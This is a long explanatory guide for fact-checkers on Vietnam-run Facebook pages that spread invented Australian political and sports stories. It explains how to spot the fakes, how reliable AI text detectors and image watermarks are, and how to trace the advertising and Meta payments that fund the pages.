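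A politician's denial of a scandal is weaker evidence, because politicians also deny true stories. Hanson's denial that she had collapsed in parliament was easy to believe mainly because a chamber full of people would have seen a real collapse. A checker shouldn't read anything into a lack of reply, such as when Albanese's office did not respond to AFP's questions about the pages.

Finally, the story may contradict itself or well-known facts. One post about a challenge to Sussan Ley's leadership of the Liberal Party called her its deputy leader. A web page about a bushfire emergency said the fires had started two years earlier but that people were in imminent danger now. Mood Space reported that the television presenter Karl Stefanovic had interviewed Health Minister Mark Butler on the Today Show. Elmas points out that Stefanovic had left the programme's network in June and that the picture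 showed Treasurer Jim Chalmers instead of Butler.

Such mistakes take seconds to spot, so it makes sense to look for them before checking the transcripts. They show that someone was careless, which is a reason to check the story further, but they don't settle whether it is false. Real newsrooms also publish photographs of the wrong minister, and a story without mistakes can still be entirely invented.

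### The recurring plots

The same few plots account for many of the stories. Recognising one tells a checker where to look first.

| Plot | Example | Where to look first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Hanson sues Albanese in the United States for bribing other politicians | Court records, statements by the supposed plaintiff | Elmas |
| Demand to repay money | Hanson tells Payman to repay $75 million | Parliamentary transcripts | Reinwald |
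| Collapse or illness | A mystery illness strikes the Sydney Swans forward Charlie Curnow | The club's announcements | Reinwald and Banfield |
| Live television clash | Credlin insults Environment Minister Murray Watt in a debate | The broadcaster's recordings | Elmas |
| Sudden gift | Hanson gives almost $500,000 to veterans, farmers and rural healthcare | The donor's and recipients' announcements | Elmas |
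| Death | Melbourne Storm announces that Kamikamica has died | The club, the family | Reinwald and Banfield |
| Refusal to support a campaign | AFL and NRL players boycott diversity events | The player's club | Reinwald and Banfield |

A familiar plot is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a story is fake, because politicians do sue each other and footballers do fall ill. The Senate did suspend Hanson for wearing a burqa, which sounds as unlikely as most of the fakes.

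Real events also make many of the stories slow to check. In December 2025 the swimming pages claimed that Watt had attacked Albanese over the new website of the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service. The $96.5 million redesign was real, people had criticised it, and Watt had said he was "not happy" with it. Elmas found no record of Watt criticising Albanese or making the "emotional statement" in the story.

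A search for the website returns plenty of genuine coverage, because part of the story is real. If it had all been invented, the search would have found nothing and the check would have taken a minute. None of the coverage contradicts the post, since journalists don't report that a minister did not make a statement. The checker therefore has to read enough of it to learn what Watt did say, and a reader who doesn't may take the real coverage as confirmation. The story about Hastie and the 30-year prison term works the same way, as Elmas explains, because Hastie had criticised the government over the return of Australian citizens from Syria.

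Checking every story this way is impractical when a single page posts 11 times a day. Elmas's December article covered about ten stories from the three swimming pages together, which was a sensible way to save effort. It also gave readers a reason to distrust the next story from those pages, which is more useful than ten separate verdicts.

### How AI text detectors work

An AI text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, describes two main approaches.

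GPTZero measures how predictable the words in a text are. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word. After "the prime minister broke down in", "tears" gets a high probability and "Wagga" a low one. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the whole text is, based on these probabilities. The software averages the negative logarithms of the words' probabilities and then reverses the logarithm. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text by language models tends to have low perplexity. It also tends to be evenly predictable, while people mix predictable sentences with unusual ones, so GPTZero also looks at how much the predictability varies, which is known as burstiness.

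Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, programs trained on large numbers of texts of known origin to tell human writing from AI writing. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that their program mislabels as AI and train it further on those to reduce false accusations.

A checker can also ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and a prompt, without web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the detector Pangram 4.1. Unlike Pangram, Gemini also gave reasons and quoted the passages behind them, which a journalist can inspect and disagree with. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the paper's authors works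 at Pangram Labs, although the price comparison does not favour the company.

AFP used several detectors to judge the pages' articles "likely machine-generated", including one it had helped to develop. Chen and colleagues don't name the detectors, give their error rates or say how many articles AFP tested, so readers have to judge the result from what is known about detectors in general.

### How often the detectors are wrong

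*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines two error rates for AI detectors. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector attributes to AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI texts that it attributes to people.

Epoch AI measured both with passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, who wrote them before 2022, when language models were not yet in common use. For the AI passages, the researchers gave three leading models either a plain prompt or five samples of an author's work to imitate.

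| Detector | Human passages flagged, of 495 | Plain AI passages missed, of 297 | Imitations missed, of 297 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

The results for plain prompts are probably the relevant ones for the Vietnam-run pages, because someone who posts an article describing its own story as fabricated is unlikely to put much effort into imitating an author's style. However, the test included no news, and performance clearly depends on the type of writing, since 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were for fiction.

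Two other tests did include news. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero sorted 200 human and 200 AI texts without a mistake. Only 50 of the human texts were news articles, though, and a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human news would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting all 50 right. Desai and colleagues used 1,000 recent news articles and found that general-purpose models flagged 0.5 to 5 per cent of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 older English texts of trusted human origin, and Pangram flagged none.

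These low error rates come with conditions that matter for Facebook pages:

- **Length.** Jabarian and Imas found that all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the business school. A checker should therefore test the article on the website and not a short Facebook post.
- **Language.** Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried Binoculars, a detector based on predictability, on AI texts in other languages and found that it caught only 15 per cent of them. The supposed blog behind the story of Dutton's court case was mostly in Italian.
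- **The cut-off.** Some detectors can also return a "mixed" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. The false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted less confident verdicts.
- **Editing.** Detectors are less reliable when a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the wording. The best model that Desai and colleagues tested judged the wording of such texts correctly 81 per cent of the time. A content farm that has a model rewrite somebody else's story produces text of this kind.

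A checker's own impression of the writing is an unreliable alternative. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people judge whether AI had written 300 articles. Those who rarely or never used language models did badly but were still confident. Five people who often used the models for writing did very well, so a newsroom might do better asking a colleague who works with these tools every day.

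### What a detector's flag is worth

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flagged article was written by AI depends on what share of the tested articles were. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of AI texts, wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, and tests 2,000 articles. If 100 of the articles were written by AI, it would flag 95 of those and 95 human ones, so only half the flagged articles would be AI-written. If 1,000 were written by AI, it would flag 950 of those and 50 human ones, raising the AI-written share of flagged articles to 95 per cent.

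If half of 2,000 articles are by AI, a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI articles and 5 per cent of human ones will flag 950 AI articles and 50 human ones, so 95 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one article in twenty is by AI, the same detector will flag 95 of the 100 AI articles and 95 of the 1,900 human ones, so only half of its flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of articles by AI, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

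share of flags that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The next table applies this formula to two false positive rates from the range that Desai and colleagues found for recent news. In both cases, the detector catches 95 per cent of AI texts. Two rows use real estimates from Visokay and colleagues, who calculate that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 and cite an audit of American newspapers that detected AI use in roughly 9 per cent of articles.

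| Share of tested articles by AI | Flags that are right, if *f* is 5% | Flags that are right, if *f* is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 24% (web pages) | 86% | 98% |
| 9% (US newspaper articles) | 65% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% |

AFP took its articles from content-farm websites, where AI text is probably common. If AI wrote four in five articles on such sites, even the worse detector in the table would be correct for about 99 per cent of the articles it flagged. AFP's conclusion is therefore very likely correct, but much of the confidence comes from what AFP already knew about the sites. The same result for one article from an ordinary local newspaper would deserve much less trust.

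AFP's use of several tools helps only if the tools make different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues did not treat the commercial Pangram 4 as an independent check on an open version of Pangram, because the two tended to make the same errors. Agreement between detectors that work in different ways, such as Pangram and GPTZero, should be stronger evidence.

Visokay and colleagues also measured false positives by running their detectors on web pages from before 2022, when almost no text can have been written by AI, so nearly every flag was a mistake. A newsroom could do the same with old articles from Australian news sites, then test a few dozen articles from the suspect website. If the detector flags two of 50 old articles and 45 of 50 suspect ones, the difference is worth reporting, along with the name of the tool and the numbers.

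### AI-generated images and the Haines case

Checkers have better tools for pictures than for text, because some AI companies mark the images their software produces. SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's detection tools can read. In November 2026 Driver checked for it in AUS Daily News's pictures of Helen Haines, the injured member of parliament.

The first picture, posted on 17 November, was set outside the Supreme Court of Victoria. Google's detector found a watermark indicating that someone had created or edited the image with OpenAI's software. The detector also found a watermark in a picture of police leading away the man charged over Haines's injuries. A second post said Haines had announced that she would sue him, and its pictures of both of them in court also had watermarks.

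The watermark doesn't prove that the scene is fictional, because someone who brightens a genuine photograph with an AI tool may also leave a watermark in it. Driver had other evidence that the scene was fictional. An Australian flag in the first picture lacked the Commonwealth Star, the large star beneath the Union Jack. The court entrance looked nothing like the vaulted arches of the real building, which anyone can see on Google Street View. Press photographs from October showed the accused man leaving a different court, and he didn't resemble the man in the post. Haines had made no public appearance since the incident, and Driver found no credible report of the words the posts attributed to her.

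A missing watermark proves very little, because plenty of image software doesn't add one. Without one, checkers depend on visible mistakes. Flags are a good place to start, as mistakes in them also exposed an AI-generated picture of Albanese in tears that Reinwald examined in March. A picture on one of the Collingwood pages showed the player Scott Pendlebury in a jersey with a "Grand Oval 2025" patch, apparently a garbled version of the grand final patch, although Collingwood wasn't in that year's grand final. One picture on that page had a visible Gemini watermark. Image software is improving, however, so checkers can't rely on future pictures containing mistakes such as a flag with the wrong number of stars.

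### What AI changed

Ben James, editor of AAP FactCheck, believes the football pages could not exist without AI. He told Reinwald and Banfield that the operators in Vietnam probably know very little about the players, teams and local issues they post about. He said AI lets them find emotional topics and quickly produce convincing stories for Australian fans. Doing this "just a few years ago" would have been "impossible to pull off", he said.

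People in Vietnam were running spam pages for foreigners before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Lead Stories wrote about such networks as early as 2021, and ISD reported on the QAnon pages in 2022. AFP traces the business to Vietnam's low labour and electricity costs, which have long supported click farms. People could therefore run pages from Vietnam, attract foreign followers and make up political stories without AI.

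The number of posts doesn't by itself prove that AI was necessary. Lead Stories calls the almost one million posts in the Belgian and Dutch investigation "a staggering number" and credits AI tools. But spread over two years and more than 750 pages, that is fewer than two posts per page per day, which a few dozen people could manage by copying and pasting. They could also replace Mark Kelly's name with Pauline Hanson's without a language model.

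The older pages needed material to copy, and Americans had already written plenty about QAnon, but nobody had written hundreds of scandal stories about Australian swimmers, AFL coaches and a senator from Western Australia. Before language models, an operator would have had to pay someone who wrote good English and followed Australian news to produce them, and hire other writers for Dutch, Polish and Swedish readers.

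Research on other propaganda also suggests that AI helps most with language. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with people who make or fight such material, many of them in Taiwan and India. One interviewee had seen accounts produce good content in several languages faster than real Taiwanese people could have translated it. Operators in India still paid people to post, because labour was cheap, but used AI to vary the wording so that the posts were harder to recognise as a campaign. The near-identical posts on the pages about Australian politics suggest that some of their operators haven't bothered to vary the wording.

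The best measurement of AI's effect on output comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed site. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a separate study despite the title, compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study covered nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled while the articles remained as persuasive as before. That is a large gain, but the site was already running without AI. It also had political backers, so the result may not carry over to a business that has to cover its costs from advertising.

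AI has probably cut those costs more than anything else has. In *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025), Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-tracking company Alethea, says AI lowers the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. Eib gave no price per article, but the detection tests allow a rough estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol read a document of about 750 words and wrote a reasoned judgement of it for less than three cents. Writing a fake news story of that length probably costs about the same, and at that price a story can make a profit from a handful of readers.

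James is therefore probably right that operators who don't know Australia could not have produced so many different Australian stories a few years ago, at least not at a profit, but "impossible" is too strong for the business as a whole. AI also hasn't given the operators much knowledge of the country, as the post about Ley, the supposed deputy leader, shows. A comparison like the one for DCWeekly.org would give a firmer answer. The former Emmerdale pages would be good candidates if anyone saved their posts from when they covered the soap opera.

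## How to trace the money

A story that costs about three cents to write doesn't have to earn much to make a profit. The money can come from advertisements on the websites the posts link to, or from Meta, which pays some Facebook accounts for popular posts through its Content Monetization program. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026), a newsletter from the Melbourne university, covers accounts that posted deepfakes of Hanson and Credlin. Most of these accounts seemed to be after money, and they most commonly sought it by linking to websites with advertisements.

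The form of a post usually shows how its author hopes to make money. The posts about de Minaur's "shocking statement" left out what he said because the website earns nothing until readers leave Facebook to find out. A picture with a question under it gives readers no reason to leave. Whoever posts it probably wants Meta to pay for the response, or wants to gain followers and use or sell that following later. A page can also do both, so a link to a website doesn't rule out payments from Meta.

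### From a click to a payment

Suppose a reader in Brisbane taps the link under an invented story about Hanson.

1. The reader's browser loads the article, and code in the article asks an ad exchange for advertisements. The request normally includes the website's address, the reader's rough location and the type of phone.
2. The exchange offers the space to many advertisers at once, and their software bids for it automatically. An insurer that wants to reach older Queenslanders may bid without anyone at the company having heard of the website.
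3. The winning advertisement appears beside the story. The exchange charges the advertiser, and the companies that handled the sale keep a share.
4. The rest goes into the website owner's account. The owner receives the balance later, usually once a month.

Many small websites use a service such as Google AdSense, which fills their ad space and pays the owner. The Cambodia-linked network of 39 fake American news sites earns its money this way, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate.

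Advertisers generally pay much more to reach people in rich countries, which explains why someone in Vietnam would write about the Australian Senate. An investigator should therefore open the website from an Australian internet connection. Someone in Hanoi would see different advertisements, and perhaps none from Australian companies.

Google or one of its competitors probably holds a name and bank details for whoever earns money from a given site, because the company that makes the final payment needs to know where to send it. Those details would be much better evidence of ownership than a page's transparency record, but outsiders can normally see only the advertising account number.

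### What the seller file shows

The account number often appears in ads.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the companies that may sell its advertising space. Advertisers use the file to avoid buying from impostors. Anyone can open it in a browser by typing "/ads.txt" after the site's address. A typical line looks like this, with an invented company and number:

`adcompany.example, 48213, DIRECT`

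The line gives the advertising company, the seller's account number there, and the seller's relationship to the site. DIRECT means the site's owner controls the account, and RESELLER means the owner has authorised someone else to sell the space.

An investigator can look up the account number in the list of sellers that many advertising companies publish, usually in a file called sellers.json. The list may give the name of a business, although some companies let sellers keep their names confidential. The investigator can then search for the same number on other websites. A match is much stronger evidence of a link if the account is marked DIRECT, because thousands of unrelated sites use the same big resellers.

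The file lists who may sell the advertising space, whether or not they have sold any. To find which account is in use, an investigator has to look for the identifier in the code of an article that is showing advertisements. Both the file and the code are worth saving, since the owner can change them in a minute.

A Philippine case shows how a matching AdSense code can add to the evidence that websites are connected. VERA Files' *Fact Check Yearender* describes two websites, pinoynews.info and du30community.info, that published unfounded or misleading political stories. A Facebook page for supporters of President Rodrigo Duterte had shared stories from both, but fans might share anything that flatters their side. The sites also had the same AdSense code, which sharing by fans would not explain.

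Domain registrations are another place to look for an owner. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate could find a registrant's location for only eight of the 39 sites in the Cambodia-linked network, but all eight locations were in Cambodia's Siem Reap province. All 33 registration dates it could recover fell between December 2025 and October 2026. Owners can often hide their registration details, as the missing locations suggest, but a site can't collect advertising money without an advertising account.

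### Who pays for the advertisements

The advertisers may be respectable organisations. Lavigne and colleagues found that public bodies and companies, some of them Canadian, had unknowingly helped to fund the network of 340 pages through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. La Presse Canadienne (2026), in *Des chercheurs mettent au jour un réseau de fausses nouvelles*, notes that invented news gets through in Canada even though Meta blocks real news there to avoid laws that would make it help pay for journalism.

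A screenshot of a government advertisement beside a fake story is good evidence that public money reached the site, but it doesn't show how much. If a site earns $5 per thousand visits, one visit brings in half a cent, possibly from several advertisers. To find the total it spent, a department or company has to ask its advertising agency which websites carried its advertisements and what each placement cost. Australian advertisers could do this now for the sites in the AFP and AAP FactCheck reports.

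Advertisers can tell their software to avoid certain subjects, but this doesn't always help. DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, found more than 200 sports websites filled with AI-generated or stolen articles, some with names such as "BBC Sportss". According to AdExchanger's *AI Slop Spoofs Popular Sports Sites*, the ad companies Criteo and Sharethrough served advertisements, some for major brands, on many of these sites. DoubleVerify thinks the sites' operators choose sport because advertisers consider it safer than hard news.

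Advertisers' preference for sport could be one reason the Australian pages began with swimming and tennis. Their later switch to politics suggests that the extra clicks earned them more than they lost by leaving sport, or that the ad exchanges didn't notice the change.

### Payments from Meta

Meta started the Content Monetization program in 2024 by combining several older schemes, such as payments for ads on short videos. Members can earn money from public videos, photos, stories and text posts. Rest of World's *Creators are cashing in on a "Facebook renaissance"* explains that the program pays according to how well a post performs instead of giving its author a share of the ad revenue. An account can therefore earn money without a website or an advertising account of its own.

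Accounts can join only by invitation. They can register their interest, but Meta hasn't published its criteria for choosing them, according to a Deakin University media scholar writing in the technology magazine Stuff. Since March 2026 Meta has given more weight to "qualified views" (views it accepts as eligible for payment), watch time and deeper engagement. Members can see roughly what they earn per thousand qualified views, but Meta doesn't disclose how it calculates payments. YouTube, by comparison, tells its creators that they get 55 per cent of net advertising revenue from ordinary videos.

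The best public figures for the whole program are from ABC NEWS Verify. Facebook paid nearly US$3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, according to EMARKETER's report on the ABC's investigation, *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. That averages roughly US$185 per account for the year, or $15 a month.

A typical account probably earned much less than the average of $185, and a few earned far more, because popularity on social media is usually very uneven. As a hypothetical example, if 1 per cent of the accounts received half the money, each of them would have earned about $9,300 and each of the others about $94. The average has probably fallen. Rest of World reports payments of $2 billion in 2024 and about 2.7 million users in the older schemes. Compared with those figures, the number of paid accounts seems to have grown about sixfold while the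 money grew by half, although the two counts of accounts may not measure quite the same thing.

ABC NEWS Verify also found that Meta was paying Australian accounts that appeared to break its rules. They included the anti-vaccine campaigner Monica Smit, who joined Meta's payment program in September 2025, and The Noticer, a far-right outlet that joined two months later. Both are Australian and have political views of their own, so the finding doesn't show that Meta pays the Vietnam-run pages. It does show that outsiders can sometimes find out whether and when an account joined. An investigator should try this for the pages in the AFP and AAP FactCheck reports.

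Asking Meta may not help. Nieman Lab reports that Meta wouldn't tell ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, whether any of the 95 hoax pages Silverman found were in the program.

Publishing false stories doesn't reliably disqualify an account from Meta's payments. The Social Science Research Council's *New Report* summarises a study of 290 pages, each of which one of Meta's fact-checking partners had checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Some pages collected as many as 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused their payments, and Meta invited accounts with up to 464 fact-checks to join the new program. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that Meta invited nine accounts. That is a small number, but Meta chose the accounts itself and had access to their records.

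AFP and AAP FactCheck still check posts for Meta in Australia, so Meta has ratings for many of these stories and could use them to decide whom to pay. EMARKETER argues that Meta's old ban on payments for content rated false lost its meaning in January 2025, when the company ended its fact-checking programme, but this is true of the United States at most.

### The Indonesian creators

In August 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Ariel Bogle and Aqwam F Hanifan into Indonesians who earn money from Meta by posting in Australian and American political groups. *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a woman in West Java who posts AI-generated pictures and questions about Islam. She chooses groups about Pauline Hanson and Charlie Kirk, the American conservative activist, but doesn't follow overseas politics or know who leads either country.

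She finds some of the groups through Facebook's own recommendations. Others come from Indonesian chat groups, where creators exchange tips on which Facebook groups pay best. Meta didn't answer the Guardian's questions, but said it had suspended seven of 14 Hanson groups the newspaper identified in June.

As far as anyone has shown, the Indonesian creators and the people who run the Vietnam-based pages are separate. The creators in the Guardian's investigation post in groups and receive money from Meta. The Vietnam-based operators mostly publish on their own pages and send readers to websites. Both can still reach the same Hanson supporters, sometimes with the same text, as Elmas found when Indonesian users reposted the story about Credlin.

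If someone copies a post from a Vietnam-run page and keeps its link, an investigator should check whether that person is connected to the linked site. Someone whom Meta pays for reactions gains nothing from the link.

### Facebook and Google paid clickbait farms before

Both kinds of payment are much older than the Australian pages. In *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, Hao (2021) reported for MIT Technology Review that the two companies were paying millions of dollars to people who ran clickbait pages around the world.

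The Facebook money came largely from Instant Articles, a scheme that Meta has since closed. Articles opened inside the Facebook app, where Facebook could place advertisements in them and keep 30 per cent of the revenue. Big American and European publishers soon lost interest because the payments were too low, but a clickbait operator in Myanmar could earn thousands of dollars a month, or ten times the average salary. Posting one article on several pages could as much as double the number of people who clicked on it, so Facebook was in effect paying operators to post duplicates.

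Hao worked with Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, to look for such pages in Cambodia and Vietnam. Allen's software grouped pages that coordinated to post the same material for readers in other countries. They then checked the groups against Facebook's lists of publishers registered for its payment schemes. They found more than 2,000 pages in groups that either included a registered page or heavily promoted one.

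Facebook called the analysis flawed and said that many of the pages had never earned anything from the company. That is a fair objection, since a publisher list shows only who may receive money. But Facebook also confirmed that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered, whereas Hao had put the figure at 35 per cent.

Some operators earned money from both Google and Facebook. One network, run partly from North Macedonia, had eight Facebook pages and five websites, and every website was registered with both Google's AdSense and Facebook's advertising network. Operators in a private Cambodian group had already shared spreadsheets of the most popular Facebook groups in 20 countries, including Australia.

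### What one page might earn

Nobody outside the business knows what the Vietnam-run pages earn, but a rough estimate can show whether the sums are plausible. Take a page that depends only on website advertising:

- **Posts:** 11 a day for 30 days, or 330 a month. The posting rate is the average that Reinwald found for The Australian in March 2026. This assumes that the page keeps it up all month and that every post has a link.
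- **Visits:** 1,000 to the website from each post. This is an assumption.
- **Rate:** $5 for the website's owner from every thousand visits, after the advertising companies have taken their share. This is also an assumption.

The page then brings in 330,000 visits and earns 330 × $5 = $1,650 a month.

The Canadian study can be used to check the figure of 1,000 visits a post. Its 340 pages drew about 95 million reactions, comments and shares on 355,296 posts, or roughly 267 a post. This isn't a count of visits, because some people click without reacting and others react without clicking. But 1,000 visits a post would mean nearly four clicks for every reaction, comment or share, which seems high. The median page in that network had 11,000 followers, so with 11 posts a day at 1,000 visits each, it would need as many clicks a day as it has followers.

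Allen found in 2019 that 75 per cent of the people who saw posts from Macedonian and Kosovan clickbait farms had never followed the pages. Facebook's software had recommended the posts to them. A popular page could therefore get 1,000 visits a post, but 270 may be a better guess for an ordinary page.

There is no comparable check on the rate. It depends on where the readers are, how many advertisements the site places around each story and how many companies take a cut, so the next table also includes rates of $1 and $10. These limits are assumed, not measured.

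| Visits from each post | At $1 per thousand | At $5 per thousand | At $10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (assumed) | $33 | $165 | $330 |
| 270 (one for each reaction, comment or share in the Canadian study) | $89 | $446 | $891 |
| 1,000 (assumed) | $330 | $1,650 | $3,300 |
| 3,000 (assumed) | $990 | $4,950 | $9,900 |

The highest figure is 300 times the lowest, so $1,650 is not a reliable estimate of what a page earns. The table is still useful for judging whether the work is worth doing. Assuming an average Vietnamese wage of about $300 a month, the original $1,650 estimate is five and a half times that wage. With 270 visits a post, the page would earn one and a half times the wage at the middle rate and less than a third of it at the lowest.

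However, one person can run several pages and post the same story on all of them. At three cents each, 330 stories cost only about $10, which leaves a little money even in the worst case in the table. The operator also has to pay for the website, and perhaps for the page if someone else built up its followers.

By the same method, the whole Canadian network would have earned about $475,000 if each of its 95 million reactions, comments and shares came with one visit and the sites earned $5 per thousand visits. Over the roughly 17 months from January 2025 until the study came out in June 2026, that is about $28,000 a month, or some 90 average wages. At $1 per thousand visits, it would be fewer than 20 wages. Even the larger monthly sum is only about $80 for each of the 340 pages, mainly because most of them posted much less often than The Australian.

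Twinmark Media, a Philippine clickbait company that took up politics during the 2016 presidential election, offers another comparison. According to Hao, Facebook and Google had paid it as much as $8 million by 2019, when Facebook removed 220 of Twinmark's pages. That is about $36,000 a page, or $1,000 a month if spread over three years. Neither Facebook nor Google confirmed the total, and Twinmark may also have earned money from other pages. But the result is in the same range as the original estimate of $1,650 for one busy page, so that estimate isn't absurd for a successful operator.

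Estimating earnings from Meta's program would require the number of qualified views and the rate Meta pays for them. The average of $15 a month can't replace these figures because it combines full-time operators with people who posted one video that happened to do well. If an operator shows a journalist a payment statement, the journalist should check which accounts and months it covers before using it to estimate what others earn.

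### Who could stop which payment

No single company controls all the income. The right one to approach depends on where the money comes from.

| What to stop | Who can do it | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income from a website | Google or another advertising company, by closing the seller's account | Sales through other advertising companies; payments from Meta |
| One organisation's spending on a website | The advertiser, by excluding the site or buying space only on approved sites | Everyone else's advertising |
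| Meta's payments to an account | Meta, by removing the account from the program | Posts with links, and the website's advertising income |
| Visits from Facebook to a website | Meta, by blocking links to the site | Visits from search engines and other social media |

Google has acted when reporters sent it evidence. After BuzzFeed News asked about a network of fake Canadian news sites, Google removed them from AdSense and said they had broken its rules on "deceptive practices and misrepresentation", according to *These “Canadian” Websites and Facebook Pages Are Actually Run From Overseas*. It was more lenient in 2021 with the five websites run partly from North Macedonia. A spokesperson told Hao that Google had removed ads from hundreds of their pages, but that the sites could still earn money. Losing ads on old articles won't cost an operator much if new ones can be produced for three cents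 each.

Meta told ABC NEWS Verify that it had "clear policies" on who may earn money and that it was not its role "to police offensiveness". It also says it disables the earnings of creators who break its rules and may remove repeat offenders from the program. The remark about offensiveness reasonably answers complaints about Australians with extreme opinions, but not complaints about a page that invents a politician's words, because Meta's own rules forbid payment for misinformation.

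An account that Meta cuts off may not stay cut off. Hao found that clickbait pages had remained in Facebook's payment schemes for hundreds of days before the company acted. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, told her that operators could then appeal to a separate team, which made only basic checks, and be reinstated within hours. Meta has since replaced those schemes, so the delays may be shorter now, but the 30 "false" ratings in the study of repeat offenders suggest that it is still slow to act.

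The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Ads for News, News for Ads* (2026) argues that the current advertising market favours disinformation in both reach and revenue, and that governments have a role in reforming it. The Deakin scholar in Stuff wants Meta to disclose which accounts and kinds of content it pays for, and to let independent auditors examine those decisions. Disclosure would also spare investigators much of the guesswork about the Vietnam-run pages.

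For now, the most useful thing an investigator can send Google or another advertising company is the account number from a site's code or seller file, along with saved copies of the false stories. After a complaint about one article, the company may remove advertisements from that article alone. If several websites use the same account, closing it stops that company's payments to all of them, including any the investigator hasn't found.

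## How to decide whether this is a business or foreign interference

A page that earns advertising income may also have a political purpose. Its operator could be selling advertisements to cover costs or to pass for an ordinary content farm.

"Foreign interference" has two meanings, which makes the argument about the Vietnam-run pages harder to follow. In public debate it often means any meddling by foreigners, which includes these pages. In Australian law it is a crime that requires a link to a foreign government or a related body. A private company in Hanoi that invents stories about Hanson for its own profit doesn't commit that crime, however much harm the stories do.

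### The case for a business

Dali Kaafar, executive director of Macquarie University's Cyber Security Hub, told Reinwald that the links between the three imitation news outlets fit an "industrialised content" model, in which operators make large amounts of cheap, news-like material and spread it on social media to earn money from clicks and advertising. Kaafar thinks politics suits this model because people react to political stories and share them. Ken Gamble, the cybercrime investigator, also thought the pages probably existed to maximise profit.

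The way the posts are written supports the view that this is a business. The posts about de Minaur's "shocking statement" didn't say what the statement was, so anyone who didn't click missed it. Leaving it out is a normal way to sell clicks. A propagandist would want as many people as possible to see the message, and so would put it in the post itself.

Some of the pages have also changed subject. The page called The Australian used to be an Emmerdale fan page, and others switched from swimming to politics or from another country to Australia. Unless the pages changed owners, this suggests a business looking for a better market.

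### The case for interference

A One Nation spokesperson told Chen and colleagues that the pages were "a clear case of foreign interference in domestic Australian politics". AFP's report includes no evidence from the party that a government was involved, but a better case for interference is possible.

The people who run the pages hide who they are. They have posed as swimming fans and as a national newspaper, and one page falsely claimed to be authorised by an Australian lobby group. Many of their stories are about subjects that already divide Australians, such as transgender athletes and Muslim immigration. Some pages attracted sports fans first and posted about politics later, which is also how a campaign might reach voters who avoid political pages.

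Jeannie Paterson, who helps lead a centre for AI and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told AFP that disinformation is often meant to "destabilise communities" and create distrust rather than help a particular party. She called Australia an ideal place for this at the moment. By her account, a disinformation campaign doesn't have to favour one politician, so stories that help several parties are not evidence against such a campaign. But almost any mix of angry stories would be consistent with one, including the mix a business would choose. Paterson was describing disinformation in general, and AFP doesn't quote her as naming a sponsor for these pages.

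A government could also hire a content farm. Kaafar pointed out that a network of pages with an audience can distribute polarising stories. He was talking about unintended effects, but the owner could also rent the network to a client. The website would still carry advertisements, and outsiders would see no difference. Gamble therefore thought it "premature to rule out other actors or sinister motivations" without a deeper technical investigation.

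Both political and corporate interests have been behind Vietnam-linked pages before. Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019) traced The BL, a pro-Trump publisher that used fake profiles to create Facebook groups, to Epoch Times Vietnam. That outlet belonged to a group of media with ties to the Falun Gong religious movement. After Snopes' first article, the registration of a server that The BL used changed from "Epoch Times Vietnam" to a new name. On 20 December 2019, Facebook acted against more than 900 pages, groups and accounts associated with The BL (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, *#OperationFFS*, 2019).

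The corporate precedent is a set of fake telecom news pages in Myanmar that Facebook removed. *Telecoms groups accused of disinformation tactics* (2020), a news item from the International Institute of Communications, summarises a Financial Times report on the pages. They were linked to Viettel of Vietnam and Mytel of Myanmar, and spread false stories of business failures and fraud at rival telecom companies. Viettel replied that it did not condone unethical practices and was checking Facebook's information.

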